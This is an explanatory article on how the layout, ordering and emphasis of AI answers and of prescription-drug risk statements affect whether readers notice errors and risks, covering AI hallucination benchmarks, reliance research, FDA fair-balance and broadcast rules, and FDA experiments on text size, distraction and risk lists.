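# How the presentation of AI answers changes the harm done by their errors

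## How a wrong answer turns into harm

The presentation format of an AI answer is everything that can change while its claims stay the same: sentence order, length, layout, emphasis, warnings and links. Format can affect whether a reader notices a mistake, looks it up or acts on it anyway, so the same mistake can do more harm in one format than in another.

Much of the relevant research predates AI chatbots. The US fair balance rule requires drug advertisements to present risks and benefits in comparable depth and prominence, and researchers have tested many ways of showing and speaking those risks. Others have studied how people read labels and warnings. More recent experiments show readers AI answers, often with a deliberate mistake, and record what the readers do.

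### One answer in two formats

Suppose that someone asks a chatbot about ibuprofen for a headache. One possible answer runs:

> Ibuprofen works well for most tension headaches. Adults can take 200 to 400 mg every four to six hours, up to 1,200 mg a day. Food makes it easier on the stomach. People who take a blood thinner should ask a doctor before using ibuprofen, because the combination can cause serious bleeding.

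Another runs:

> **People who take a blood thinner should ask a doctor before using ibuprofen, because the combination can cause serious bleeding.** Ibuprofen works well for most tension headaches. Adults can take 200 to 400 mg every four to six hours, up to 1,200 mg a day. Taking it with food is easier on the stomach.

Both versions make the same claims. The sentence about blood thinners is a caveat, a statement that limits a particular claim, here by naming people it doesn't apply to. For a reader who takes the blood thinner warfarin, the general advice is wrong and only the caveat corrects it. The first version puts the caveat last, after the dose the reader came for. The second puts it first and in bold, which gives it more salience, meaning that it stands out more from the surrounding text. Neither version has a disclaimer, a general statement such as "AI can make mistakes" that is the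 same for every answer.

Suppose that both versions gave the daily limit as 2,400 mg, twice the limit on US over-the-counter labels. Moving the caveat about blood thinners would not help readers catch this error, because neither version gives them a reason to doubt the number. A format that brings a true limitation to the attention of the people it concerns may not help them notice a false claim.

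### How often leading models are wrong

False claims remain common in the newest systems, at least on hard questions. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark called AA-Omniscience, which tests factual recall in business, law, health, software and other fields. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a "hallucination rate" of 59% on this benchmark in November 2026. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, also from the firm, defines the rate as incorrect answers as a share of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals, rather than as a share of all answers. The rate therefore shows how often a model guesses when it does not know.

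The share of all questions that a model gets wrong is much lower. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the benchmark with 79% correct and a net score of 67. Since the net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, Fable must have got about 12% of the questions wrong. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon got only 58% right but had a hallucination rate of 11%. That works out to wrong answers on about 5% of all questions. Leaving partial answers aside, about 13% of the answers Fable gave were wrong, compared with 7% of Carbon's.

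Artificial Analysis has removed questions that became too easy, so error rates in everyday use are probably lower than these. Newer models also don't always guess less. GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the September figures of Artificial Analysis (2026), but GPT-6.2 Astra guessed more often than GPT-6 Astra. Guesses are hard for readers to spot because they can be written in the same fluent prose as known facts.

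### From the screen to the decision

An error passes through several stages before it hurts anyone. First, the system displays it. The reader may miss or misread any caveat or mark that applies to it. The reader may then doubt the claim, may check it, and finally may act on it.

A caveat can fail to protect the reader at each stage. The reader on warfarin may stop at the dose and never reach the caveat. She may read it without knowing that warfarin is a blood thinner. She may understand it and decide that one tablet will not matter. Bold type helps with the first failure but does little for the others. Naming warfarin in the caveat would help with the second, though it would also add to the answer's content.

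The last three stages need separate names, and the usual ones follow Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*:

- **Skepticism** is the recognition that an answer may be wrong or may need checking.
- **Verification** is the act of checking it against another source. An attempt can fail, for instance when the reader skims the source or when the source repeats the mistake.
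- **Reliance** is the answer's effect on what the reader decides.

One stage does not always lead to the next. A person in a hurry may doubt an answer and use it anyway. Another may reject a correct answer on a vague suspicion, without checking it. A third may check, find no error because the search was poor, and become more confident in a false answer.

When the stages do follow one another, readers are lost at each one, and the losses compound. In an invented example, 60% of readers see a warning mark beside a false claim, 80% of those understand it, half of those doubt the claim, half of the doubters check it, and 80% of the checks succeed. The mark then leads fewer than 10% of readers to discover the error. A bolder mark that 90% of readers see would raise this to about 14% if the other rates stayed the same. An experiment that measured only noticing would show a gain of 30 percentage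 points, even though discovery rose by only about five.

### Counting the harm

People deciding whether to use an AI's answer can make the mistake of accepting or acting on a wrong answer (overreliance) or of rejecting or ignoring a right one (underreliance). *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on decisions made with AI advice, describes appropriate reliance as avoiding both mistakes by telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly.

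Both belong in any estimate of the harm from a format:

> expected harm = (wrong answers acted on × harm of each) + (right answers discarded × loss from each)

The second term, the harm from ignoring right answers, is easy to forget because people rarely report a headache that went untreated or a correct legal deadline that they ignored. It can still be the larger term, since right answers usually far outnumber wrong ones.

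In an invented example, 500 of 10,000 answers are wrong. With format A, plain text, readers act on 70% of the wrong answers and 90% of the right ones. With format B, which puts a heavy general warning above every answer, they act on 50% of the wrong answers and 70% of the right ones. With format C, which marks individual doubtful claims, they act on 50% of the wrong answers and 88% of the right ones.

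| Format | Wrong answers acted on | Right answers discarded | Share of all answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: plain text | 350 | 950 | 89% |
| B: heavy general warning | 250 | 2,850 | 69% |
| C: targeted mark | 250 | 1,140 | 86% |

Compared with A, formats B and C each prevent 100 wrong actions, but B loses 1,900 more right answers and C loses 190 more. B is therefore better than A only if a wrong action does more than 19 times as much harm as a lost right answer. For C, the threshold is 1.9 times. A ratio above 19 is easy to believe when the wrong action is an overdose and the lost answer would have cured a headache slightly sooner, but hard to believe when the question is which film to watch. C is better than B at any ratio because it prevents the same number of wrong actions and loses 1,710 fewer right answers.

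The threshold equals the number of right answers per wrong one, multiplied by the fall in acceptance of right answers and divided by the fall in acceptance of wrong ones. With 19 right answers to each wrong one, that gives 19 × 20/20 = 19 for B and 19 × 2/20 = 1.9 for C. The system's accuracy therefore matters as much as the readers' behavior. If only 1% of answers were wrong and readers behaved as before, the threshold would rise to 99 for B and 9.9 for C. On AA-Omniscience, Claude Fable 5.2 gives 79 right answers to about 12 wrong ones, which would put B's threshold between six and seven. A blanket warning that makes sense on a system's hardest questions may therefore do more harm than good on its easy ones, where fewer answers are wrong.

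The formula's simplifications can mislead. It uses an average harm, but a format might prevent a hundred trivial errors and let through one that kills somebody. Where errors differ that much, the harm from each class needs to be calculated separately and then added up. The formula also overstates the loss from discarding a right answer when the reader finds the same fact elsewhere a few minutes later. Discarding a wrong answer can still lead to harm if the reader's own idea was worse.

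*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) scores decisions by their payoffs and compares the AI's recommendation with what the person would have chosen alone. When the two are about equally likely to be right, it hardly matters which one the person follows, so the score shows little loss. A simple count of accepted errors would give that case the same weight as one in which the person alone was much more likely to be right.

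### Less trust or better discrimination

Formats B and C reduce overreliance by the same amount, but only C improves discrimination, which is how much more often readers accept right answers than wrong ones. Discrimination is 20 percentage points under both A (90 minus 70) and B (70 minus 50), and 38 points under C. The heavy warning in B made readers warier of all answers without helping them tell right ones from wrong ones. Discrimination is zero both for a reader who accepts every answer and for one who rejects every answer, so a change in general trust is weak evidence about safety.

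A trust rating, the usual questionnaire measure, would very likely fall under B and barely move under C. A researcher who wanted to lower trust in unreliable AI would therefore pick B, while one who took high trust as a sign of quality would pick A. Counting how often readers agree with the AI has the same defect, because readers accept 89% of all answers under A and 86% under C, which looks like a negligible difference. If readers of a fourth format also accepted 86% of answers, but regardless of whether they were right, they would act on about 430 wrong answers, which is more than the 350 under A and over 70% more than the 250 under C.

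Real experiments show the same separation. Guo and colleagues split the shortfall in people's performance into two parts. They first compute the payoff of an ideal chooser, who follows the AI exactly when its recommendation has a higher expected payoff than the person's own choice. They then compute the best payoff possible for someone who accepts the AI's recommendation as often as the participants did but chooses in which cases. The gap between these two payoffs is the reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall. The gap between the second payoff and what participants actually earned is the discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases.

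Guo and colleagues applied this to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from the US law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations had improved decisions when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong, and Bansal's team suspected that people relied on the AI too much. Guo's team confirmed that participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but found that this reduced their accuracy very little. Most of the loss came from poor choices about which questions to follow it on, so a general warning that only made people follow the AI less often could have recovered only the small loss from over-reliance. The main estimate overstates how well an ideal chooser would do, because that chooser learns from the same cases used for scoring, but the conclusion held under a stricter calculation.

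A second reanalysis concerns an experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting fake hotel reviews. Some participants saw the AI's verdict with a heatmap over the words of the review, and others saw it with a statement of the AI's accuracy. The reliance loss was similar in the two groups, but the discrimination loss was smaller for those who saw the accuracy figure, meaning they chose better between the AI's judgment and their own. The AI was so much better at the task than the participants that they would have done better by always following it, whichever display they saw.

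Many studies do not collect the figures needed for such a comparison. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 reported overreliance and only 8 reported underreliance. A study that counted only overreliance would score formats B and C as equal. The most common measure, used in 16 of the studies, was the accuracy of final decisions, which treats both kinds of mistake as equally harmful. Counting each acted-on error and each discarded right answer as one mistake gives A the fewest, with 1,300, followed by C with 1,390 and B with 3,100. That ranking is correct only where a wrong action does no more damage than a missed right answer, which is seldom true in medicine.

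The experiments also differ from ordinary use. In 20 of the 22, people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, so that researchers could distinguish people the advice had persuaded from those who already agreed with it. Someone who asks a chatbot how much ibuprofen to take often has no answer of their own to compare. They therefore have less basis than the participants did for judging whether the AI is right, and depend more on whatever the format provides.

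## How drug-advertising law governs the presentation of risk

For more than sixty years, US law has regulated the format of drug-risk statements as well as their content. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires companies that advertise a prescription drug to disclose its risks prominently enough for people to notice. Otherwise a company could state all the risks truthfully and still leave most of its audience unaware of them.

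### The 1963 prominence rule

Prescription drug advertisements originally addressed doctors, mostly in medical journals, and many left out the risks. *Regulation of Prescription Drug Advertising*, a law review article by Ruge from the late 1960s, cites a Senate report on advertisements for 34 brand-name drugs, which filled 2,033 journal pages over nine months in 1958 and 1959. In 89% of them, the company left out side effects or gave them "only a short dismissal phrase". Pfizer promoted its diabetes drug Diabinese as having an "almost complete absence of unfavorable side effects", although a report prepared for the company put their incidence at 27%.

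In 1962 Congress gave the FDA authority over these advertisements. Any advertisement that suggested a use or dose now had to include a brief, true summary of the drug's effectiveness, side effects and contraindications (circumstances in which a patient should not take it).

The FDA went further in 1963 with two rules about presentation. One required a fair balance between information on effectiveness and on risks. The other required companies to present the risks reasonably close to the claims of effectiveness and with "the same relative degree of prominence", taking typography, layout and contrast into account. The industry objected that once an advertisement contained an adequate summary, the FDA had no power over the rest of it.

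In applying these rules, the FDA required companies to keep the risk text readable, label it plainly with a heading such as "Side Effects" rather than "Special Considerations", and keep pictures and headlines from overwhelming it. The agency did not count words or measure type, and a company could illustrate the drug's benefits with a photograph without adding a matching one of its side effects. Ruge argues that a prominent summary could help even doctors who never read it closely, by reminding them that the drug had limits. Those doctors would become more skeptical, but they would not learn which patients were at risk.

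Companies also argued that doctors could find full risk information elsewhere, especially in the leaflet inside the package. Ruge replies that the leaflet went to pharmacists and that doctors ignored much of the literature that companies mailed them. Pierre Garai, who wrote drug advertisements, thought that doctors should learn to spot weak claims. Ruge answers that they had no time to check, and that the evidence cited in an advertisement could be unpublished or in a hard-to-find journal.

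### Fair balance and comparable prominence today

FDA's current regulation, *21 CFR Part 202*, has separate paragraphs in section 202.1 for the amount of risk information and for its prominence. Under the fair balance rule in paragraph (e)(5)(ii), a company may not describe a drug's effectiveness in greater scope, depth or detail than the law requires unless it balances the description with a summary of true risk information. The company complies if the risk information is "comparable in depth and detail" with its claims.

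Under paragraph (e)(7)(viii), an advertisement may be misleading if the risks lack "a prominence and readability reasonably comparable" to those of the effectiveness claims. The relevant factors are typography, layout, contrast, headlines, paragraphing, white space and any other means of emphasis. Unlike the practices listed in paragraph (e)(6), those in (e)(7) do not automatically make an advertisement misleading, so the FDA has to judge each case. The regulation sets no minimum type size for risks.

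Under a third provision, (e)(3)(i), a company cannot correct a misleading passage by putting a brief true statement in another part of the advertisement. The passage must include its own qualification, which can be short if each page prominently refers readers to a fuller discussion elsewhere in the advertisement.

A company can make a drug's risks sound so alarming that people who would benefit from the drug avoid it, without breaking the fair balance or prominence rules. The rules therefore guard against something like overreliance, in which people take a drug that is wrong for them, but not against underreliance.

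### Net impression

Net impression is what an audience takes from a message as a whole, which can differ from what its sentences literally say. The idea is older than the rules on drug advertising. *Federal Regulation of Prescription Drug Advertising and Labeling* (Boland, 1970) quotes a 1924 Supreme Court decision about vinegar labels, which held that statements "not technically false or which may be literally true" can deceive. Boland's own test for a drug advertisement is whether, as a whole, it would mislead an average doctor of ordinary prudence.

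The FDA later applied similar reasoning to advertisements for the public. In its 2009 draft guidance, *Presenting Risk Information in Prescription Drug and Medical Device Promotion*, the FDA told companies to consider how a reasonable consumer would understand the whole promotion, the trade magazine MM+M reported. An advertisement with accurate statements could still break the rules if it emphasized benefits and obscured dangers. The FDA has increasingly scrutinized the overall impression of promotions in its recent enforcement letters, according to *Beyond The Fine Print*, a June 2026 column in Life Science Leader.

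An invented magazine advertisement shows how true sentences can mislead. Most of the page is a photograph of a woman laughing on a beach. Across it, in large white letters, runs this text:

> **Half the migraine days**
>
> In a 12-week trial, adults taking Tavrelin had four migraine days a month, compared with eight for adults taking a placebo. The dose is one tablet a day.

At the foot of the page, in small gray type under the heading "Additional Information", is a second passage:

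> Tavrelin can raise blood pressure. People who have had a stroke should not take it. In the trial, 1 in 25 people taking Tavrelin stopped because their blood pressure rose.

If every sentence is true and these are the drug's only major risks, the company could argue that it has met the fair balance test, because the two passages are about equally detailed. The advertisement would probably still fail on prominence, because the size, contrast and position of the text all make the benefits easier to notice, and the heading doesn't indicate that a warning follows. Someone who has had a stroke could read the headline, see the photograph, and conclude that Tavrelin is a safe way to halve her migraines, even though no sentence says so.

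The company could fix most of this without rewording any sentences by moving the stroke warning directly below the trial result, printing it in the same type and replacing the vague heading with "Risks". A reader who had had a stroke would then be much more likely to see the one warning that she should not take the drug.

The FDA can compare an advertisement with a drug's approved label, which lists the known risks. Most AI answers have no such reference text, which is one difficulty in applying a similar rule to them.

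### The five standards for television and radio

Television and radio advertisements for prescription drugs must include a major statement, which summarizes the drug's main side effects and contraindications. In 2007 Congress required companies to present it in a "clear, conspicuous, and neutral manner" and told the FDA to set standards for judging this. The FDA published those standards in November 2023 in a final rule, *Direct-to-Consumer Prescription Drug Advertisements* (2023). The rule took effect on May 20, 2024, and companies had to comply by November 20, 2024. It changed how companies must present the major statement but not its content.

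A guide for small companies that the FDA issued a month later under the same title, *Direct-to-Consumer Prescription Drug Advertisements* (2023), explains the five standards:

1. The company must use consumer-friendly language that people readily understand. It must avoid medical jargon and wording so vague that viewers could interpret it in different ways. The FDA did not set a reading-grade limit, because an unavoidable word such as "tuberculosis" can raise the grade.
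2. The spoken major statement must be at least as understandable as the rest of the soundtrack in volume, articulation and pacing. A narrator who speaks slowly about benefits cannot rush through the risks.
3. On television, the company must give the major statement in speech and on-screen text at the same time, which the rule calls dual modality. The text can be a full transcript or just the key terms, but it must use the narrator's exact words. If the narrator lists dry mouth, headache and heartburn as common side effects, the screen can show only those three terms. The text counts as staying up long enough if it appears when the corresponding speech begins and disappears at about the time it ends.
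4. On television, the text must be easy to read, given its size, font, contrast and position on the screen. The FDA does not prescribe particular fonts or colors, since different combinations can work.
5. While the major statement runs, the company must not include sounds or images that are likely to interfere with comprehension. This does not ban music or pictures, even upbeat music or amusing drawings. The FDA looks at whether the particular combination gets in the way.

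A television version of the Tavrelin advertisement would break the second standard if the narrator sped up for the stroke warning. It could break the fifth if a dog leapt into the sea and barking drowned out the warning.

Only the second standard compares the presentation of risks with the rest of the advertisement, as the 1963 rule did. The others set a minimum level of clarity, which a company could meet while presenting the benefits even more clearly. The older requirement of comparable prominence partly prevents this.

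The standards also concern the advertisement rather than its effect on viewers. None of the five requires a test of what viewers understood, although a company can ask FDA reviewers to comment on a draft before it airs. The FDA expected the rule to help people "notice, attend to, and understand" risks, which are early steps toward a decision. It estimated the cost to industry at about $31 million a year but described the benefits without quantifying them.

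### Why the FDA does not leave presentation to companies

The FDA's main argument for regulating format is that drug companies gain from presenting their products well but have no comparable business reason to communicate the drawbacks clearly. The companies spent $4.58 billion on television advertising for prescription drugs in 2020, up from $2.87 billion in 2007.

The FDA argues that patients need to understand a drug's risks even though a doctor must prescribe it and can correct misunderstandings, because patients still decide whether to see a doctor, ask about a drug, fill the prescription and keep taking it. They may also know things that the doctor does not, such as which supplements they take. The FDA cites research showing that some consumers wrongly believe companies cannot advertise drugs with serious side effects. These consumers may take the advertisement itself as evidence of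 safety, so if they miss the risk statement, they end up worse informed than if they had no view of the drug's safety.

The incentive argument explains why the rules only need to push companies toward warning people about risks, since companies already want to avoid scaring away suitable patients. It is less helpful for deciding how hard the rules should push, because companies also have some reason to warn people well. Ruge describes a 1967 case in which a court held a manufacturer liable even though it had sent doctors cards and letters about a newly discovered side effect. Its sales representatives had said nothing about the side effect in person. The threat of such lawsuits gives companies a reason to consider how a warning reaches people, though it may be too remote to affect how they edit a commercial.

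### Adequate provision

The major statement covers only the main risks. A broadcast advertisement must also contain a "brief summary" of all necessary risk information, unless the company makes "adequate provision" for people to obtain the drug's approved labeling. In practice, companies name the main risks on air and tell viewers where to find the rest.

FDA's *Consumer-Directed Broadcast Advertisements* (1999) describes one acceptable way to do this, with four parts:

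- The advertisement gives a toll-free number, and callers can have the labeling mailed to them or read aloud.
- It points to a source for people who lack internet access or do not want to identify themselves, such as a magazine advertisement or brochures in pharmacies and libraries.
- It gives a web address for the labeling.
- It tells viewers that doctors and pharmacists can provide more information.

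This arrangement keeps the commercial short, but the fuller list helps only people who look it up. Even they might have struggled to understand it, since companies generally wrote the approved labeling for health professionals. The guidance encouraged but did not require companies to collect data on how consumers used these channels and publish the results.

### The effort to end adequate provision

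In September 2025 a presidential memorandum began an effort to remove the adequate provision option. In an accompanying fact sheet, HHS, the federal health department that includes the FDA, called the option a "loophole" that the FDA had created in 1997. Strictly speaking, the option is part of the regulation, and the FDA's guidance explained how companies could use it on television and radio.

HHS argues that the option lets companies "hide safety information by placing it in another format or location" after giving a vague statement of major risks. It blames the growth of drug advertising since 1997 for confused patients, unsuitable prescriptions and wasted public money. It also says the FDA stopped policing advertisements closely, with enforcement letters falling from more than 130 a year in the late 1990s to three in 2023. HHS promised stricter enforcement and wider oversight of online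 drug promotion, including AI-generated health content and chatbots.

Most of the evidence in the fact sheet concerns drug advertising in general. One study linked exposure to commercials for statins, which lower cholesterol, with 16% to 22% higher odds that low-risk people would start taking them. That finding may justify less advertising, but it does not show that viewers would understand the risks better if commercials listed all of them. HHS cites no experiment that compared a major statement with a full list. Its plan also came less than ten months after companies had to comply with the five standards, which left little time to see whether clearer major statements had solved part of the problem.

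The federal regulatory agenda of July 2026 listed a proposed rule called "Transparency in Direct-to-Consumer Advertising", due for publication in December 2026. Levy and Wasserstein (2026) explain in *Coming Soon*, a post on the FDA Law Blog, that the rule would require companies to include the full brief summary in the broadcast itself. The FDA classed the proposal as economically significant, as Coats (2026) also reported in *FDA Prepares An 'Economically Significant' Change for Radio*. The agency expected it to cost more than $100 million a year, over three times its estimate for the 2023 rule, which did not change the content of advertisements.

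On November 11, the law professor Zywicki (2026) described the rule as "still in the early stages" in *FDA's Back-Door Drug Ad Ban Makes Paternalism Great Again*. No published proposal had been reported in the news by early December.

Critics reply that broadcast advertisements already disclose the key risks, because every one must include a major statement. Levy and Wasserstein add that the FDA once advised companies to focus on the most important risks in consumer advertisements rather than list them all. That advice concerned print, which people can read at their own pace. The case for selecting risks seems stronger on television, where a viewer who loses track cannot go back. HHS has a stronger argument about enforcement, since even a good major statement rule does little if nobody enforces it. But the FDA could send more enforcement letters without abolishing adequate provision.

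A second objection is that the rule would amount to a ban, because a commercial that recited every risk could become too long to be worth its cost. Experts interviewed for the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society's *Experts* warned of both a de facto ban and advertisements that many consumers could not follow. According to Zywicki, the FDA's own agenda entry anticipates "a decrease or cessation of product advertising". The HHS fact sheet says that broadcast drug advertisements were rare before 1997 because of the time it took to read out the safety information, which is hard to reconcile with its assurance that restoring the old policy would not unduly burden advertisers.

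The likely cost matters for the third objection, which is constitutional. Zywicki relies on *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy* (1976), in which the Supreme Court extended First Amendment protection to commercial speech. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Court still allowed states to require factual, uncontroversial information in lawyers' advertisements to prevent deception, but warned that unduly burdensome requirements could violate the First Amendment. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court objected to a required notice that could drown out the speaker's own message. HHS appears to have these limits in mind when it describes the risk statements as "factual and uncontroversial" and denies any undue burden.

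Few would dispute that a drug's approved risk information is factual, so a legal challenge would probably focus on how burdensome the requirement is and whether the longer list prevents deception. The 2023 rule was easier to defend because it changed how companies delivered a statement they already had to make. A requirement that added minutes of speech to a one-minute commercial would be much harder to defend, particularly if companies responded by no longer advertising on television.

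The advocacy group Public Citizen petitioned the FDA in July 2026 to ban the advertising of prescription drugs to consumers. *Public Citizen Petitions the FDA To Ban Direct-to-Consumer Advertising of Prescription Drugs*, an article in its newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills, explains that the group believes neither new rules nor tougher enforcement can adequately reduce the harm from these ads, which would make improving the presentation of risks the wrong remedy.

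If drug advertisements are to continue and to inform people, the choice between a major statement and a full list of risks depends on what viewers remember. A full list includes rare risks that matter greatly to a few people, but it may also obscure the common and serious ones. In the FDA's own experiments, participants remembered shorter risk lists better, which gives some support to that concern.

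## Experiments on showing and speaking drug risks

FDA researchers, often working with the research firm RTI International, have run many of the experiments on how people take in drug risks. They typically make several versions of an advertisement that differ in one or two features, such as the size of the on-screen text, and randomly assign each person to one version. The drug is usually fictitious, so that participants have no earlier opinion of it.

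The experiments mostly test memory in two ways. For recall, participants list whatever risks they can remember. For recognition, which is easier, they pick out the risks they saw from a list that also contains false ones. In many experiments, participants also say how dangerous or effective the drug seems.

### How many risks to name

A full list of risks may inform viewers better or worse than a short one, depending partly on how much they can absorb from a commercial. *FDA Officials Study Alternative Approach to Presenting Risk Info* (Mezher, 2017) describes an experiment on this question with 1,500 people: 500 with depression, 500 with insomnia and 500 with high cholesterol. Each person watched a commercial for a real drug for their condition (Abilify, Lunesta or Crestor, respectively).

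Some versions kept the original major statement. In others, the researchers cut it to risks that were serious and actionable, meaning that a patient could do something about them. This reduced the number of risks from 17 to 8 for Abilify, from 11 to 6 for Lunesta and from 6 to 4 for Crestor. Some versions also told viewers that the advertisement had not named every risk.

In all three groups, people who saw the shorter statement recalled the serious and actionable risks better. In the depression and insomnia groups, they also recognized more of these risks and more of the drug's benefits. The high cholesterol group showed no clear gain in recognizing risks or benefits, perhaps because the shorter statement in its commercial left out only two risks.

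These memory scores cover only the risks that both versions named. The researchers cut nine risks from the short Abilify commercial, and a note that other risks existed would not tell viewers what they were. If one of the nine applied to a viewer, the short version served her worse.

The longer statement in this experiment was an ordinary major statement. The researchers did not test the full brief summary that HHS wants on air. It would usually be longer still, so viewers would probably find it harder to remember.

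A long list of side effects may also make a drug seem safer. The health site MedShadow describes a study in which people who saw commercials listing every side effect rated the side effects as less severe overall than people who saw only the major ones. Viewers may average the risks instead of adding them up, so that a minor one such as dry mouth offsets a serious one such as stroke. If so, a shorter list would make viewers more wary. That would protect people who should avoid the drug but may put off some who need it.

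### Speech with matching text

FDA's main evidence for giving risks in speech and on-screen text together comes from its *Experimental Evaluation of the Impact of Distraction on Consumer Understanding of Risk* (2011), known as the Distraction Study. According to FDA's *Questions and Answers* on the study, the sample was 2,134 members of an online panel, all aged 40 or over. Half had a diagnosis of high blood pressure, and about a third had no education beyond high school.

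Each participant watched four advertisements, including a 75-second commercial for Zintria, a fictitious blood-pressure drug. During the major statement, some versions of this commercial showed key words and phrases on the screen as the narrator spoke them, while in others viewers only heard the risks.

People who both heard and read the risks understood them better, without understanding the drug's benefits any less. The FDA suggested that this lack of a trade-off might make companies more comfortable with presenting risks prominently. The FDA's executive summary does not give the size of the improvement.

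The result agrees with earlier experiments, including two published in 1989 and 1998 on television disclosures. The FDA later made dual modality one of its five standards for television. A likely reason is that a viewer who looks away can still hear the risk, and one who mishears a word can read it. The finding applies to text that repeats the narration, since text that gave different information would compete with the narrator for the viewer's attention.

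### Cheerful pictures and other distractions

Doctors and consumers had complained to the FDA about the images that companies show while a narrator reads out the risks. The Distraction Study therefore also varied how cheerful the images were and whether they matched the spoken risks. Strongly positive images made people like the drug somewhat more than mildly positive ones did. The FDA found no effect on how well people understood the risks, either from the images' cheerfulness or from whether they supported or contradicted the narration.

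The FDA suspected that participants saw no clear difference between the more and less cheerful versions. If so, the experiment provides little evidence about whether a truly joyful scene would distract people.

FDA's *A Supplementary Test of Distraction in DTC Advertising Using an Implicit Measure* (2011) followed up the agency's main study with a less direct measure of feeling. People who have just seen something pleasant tend to rate a neutral abstract picture more favorably, even when warned not to, so their ratings can reveal a liking that they do not report. The researchers showed each of 306 people over 40 one of five versions of the Zintria commercial. They found that the images affected neither these ratings nor the answers to direct questions about the drug. The small difference in liking from the main study did not reappear.

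More than half of those who began the follow-up dropped out, many because the video would not load or play properly. The dropout rate was similar for all versions, so it probably did not bias the comparison between them. But the FDA reused the original commercials, so if their images were too alike, the follow-up had the same weakness.

A later experiment used a stronger contrast and tracked where people looked. *Do Distractions in Drug Ads Put Consumers at Risk*, from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, described the FDA's plan for a 30-person pilot and a main study of 300 adults who wanted to lose more than 30 pounds. Participants would watch a commercial for a fictitious weight-loss drug with either low or high distraction during the major statement. The FDA predicted that distracting sounds and images would make viewers pay less attention to the risk text, remember less about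 the risks and see the drug as less dangerous.

The first two predictions held. Distracting elements drew people's eyes away from the risk text, and people retained less of the risk information. But they did not judge the drug to be any less risky.

The two experiments are compatible, because an image can be cheerful without demanding much attention. A couple smiling on a bench may leave a viewer free to read, while fast cuts and loud music may not. The eye-tracking study is the better guide to busy commercials, but it varied sounds and images together, so it cannot show which caused the harm.

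It also supports the FDA's standard against interfering sounds and images more strongly than the Distraction Study does. When critics of the proposed rule pointed out that study's limits, the FDA answered that it had never relied on the study and cited a larger body of research on attention, including work on music and scene changes.

Eye tracking is also useful because people report their own reading inaccurately. The Medicine Maker's *Side Effects?* describes a study of drug websites led by Mariea Hoy, an advertising professor at the University of Tennessee. About 80% of participants said they had read at least half of the risks, but the eye tracker recorded little or no reading of them. Nearly half could not recall any of the 12 risks on the site, and nobody recalled more than four. In a later experiment on print advertisements, covered by the trade publication Pink Sheet, the FDA measured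 attention by asking people and by using eye-tracking glasses.

### Text size and contrast

If on-screen text helps because people read it, it should help more when it is easier to read. Paquin, O'Donoghue and colleagues tested this in early 2018 with 1,210 adults in Tampa, Cincinnati and Los Angeles (*Bigger Is Better, High Contrast Not So Much*). Each person sat alone and watched a 60-second commercial for Zarins, a fictional asthma drug, on either a 46-inch television five feet away or a hand-held tablet.

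Seven short lines of text appeared at the bottom of the screen during the commercial, four of them about risks. One read "Increased risk of death". Capital letters were one-fiftieth, one-thirtieth or one-twentieth of the screen's height, or from just under half an inch to just over an inch on the television. The narration, pictures and wording stayed the same. The researchers also compared two levels of contrast, making 12 combinations of device, size and contrast.

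Larger text did better on nearly every measure of noticing and memory:

| Measure | Small text | Large text |
|---|---|---|
| Remembered seeing text on the screen | 71.6% | 78.9% |
| Recognition score, out of 13 | 9.64 | 10.20 |
| Risks recalled, out of 8 | 2.04 | 2.33 |
| Expected effectiveness of the drug, 1 to 7 | 5.41 | 5.14 |
| Balance of benefits and risks, 1 to 5 (higher favors benefits) | 3.49 | 3.17 |
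| Liking for the drug, 1 to 7 | 4.82 | 4.43 |

The recognition scores look high because participants earned a point for each false claim they left unticked, so someone who ticked nothing would have scored six. The recall figures are easier to interpret. Large text led to roughly one more remembered risk for every three or four viewers.

Viewers who saw the risk text in small type expected the drug, Zarins, to work better and thought its benefits outweighed its risks by more. The small type did not change how serious or likely they thought the side effects were, or how many benefits they recalled. An advertiser could therefore improve the overall impression of a drug by shrinking the risk text, without making new claims about its benefits.

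The viewing device had less consistent effects. Television viewers were somewhat more likely than tablet viewers to remember seeing the text (78.4% vs. 73.3%), but tablet viewers found it clearer and recalled slightly more risks.

Of the people who saw high-contrast text, 72.5% remembered seeing text, compared with 78.9% of those who saw low-contrast text. The researchers had expected high contrast to attract more notice. Recognition was also slightly worse with high contrast, at 9.76 against 10.04. Contrast had no significant effect on the number of risks recalled.

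Paquin and colleagues changed the layout along with the contrast, and this confound probably explains at least part of the result. The high-contrast version had white letters on a solid black band across the bottom of the screen. The low-contrast version had no band, and the letters were directly over the picture, with a thin gray outline and a shadow. Viewers are used to ignoring the black bars above and below widescreen films, so they may have ignored this band and the text inside it. Text over the picture looks more like subtitles, which people expect to read.

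Alternatively, the low-contrast letters may have held people's attention because they took more effort to read. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Among people who noticed the text, those in the high-contrast group rated it as clearer, so the black band seems to have made the words more readable but also easier to overlook. People might likewise overlook a disclaimer in a fixed strip below a chatbot's answer.

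### The toll-free reporting statement

Another FDA experiment was about the toll-free statement, which tells people how to report side effects to the agency. The researchers varied where the statement appeared in a television commercial and how long it stayed on the screen. According to RAPS, the eye-tracking study was also meant to examine how people perceived this statement.

The statement is most useful to someone who has already taken the drug, unlike a risk warning. Displaying it for longer gives viewers more time to write down the number, but may distract them from the risks if the two appear together. Viewers could therefore score high on noticing the statement but understand the drug less well.

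During the FDA's rulemaking, one commenter wanted to keep companies from putting the major statement in the middle of a commercial, between two passages about benefits, where viewers would be least likely to retain it. The FDA declined to specify where the statement must appear and said that it already considers placement when it judges whether an advertisement is balanced.

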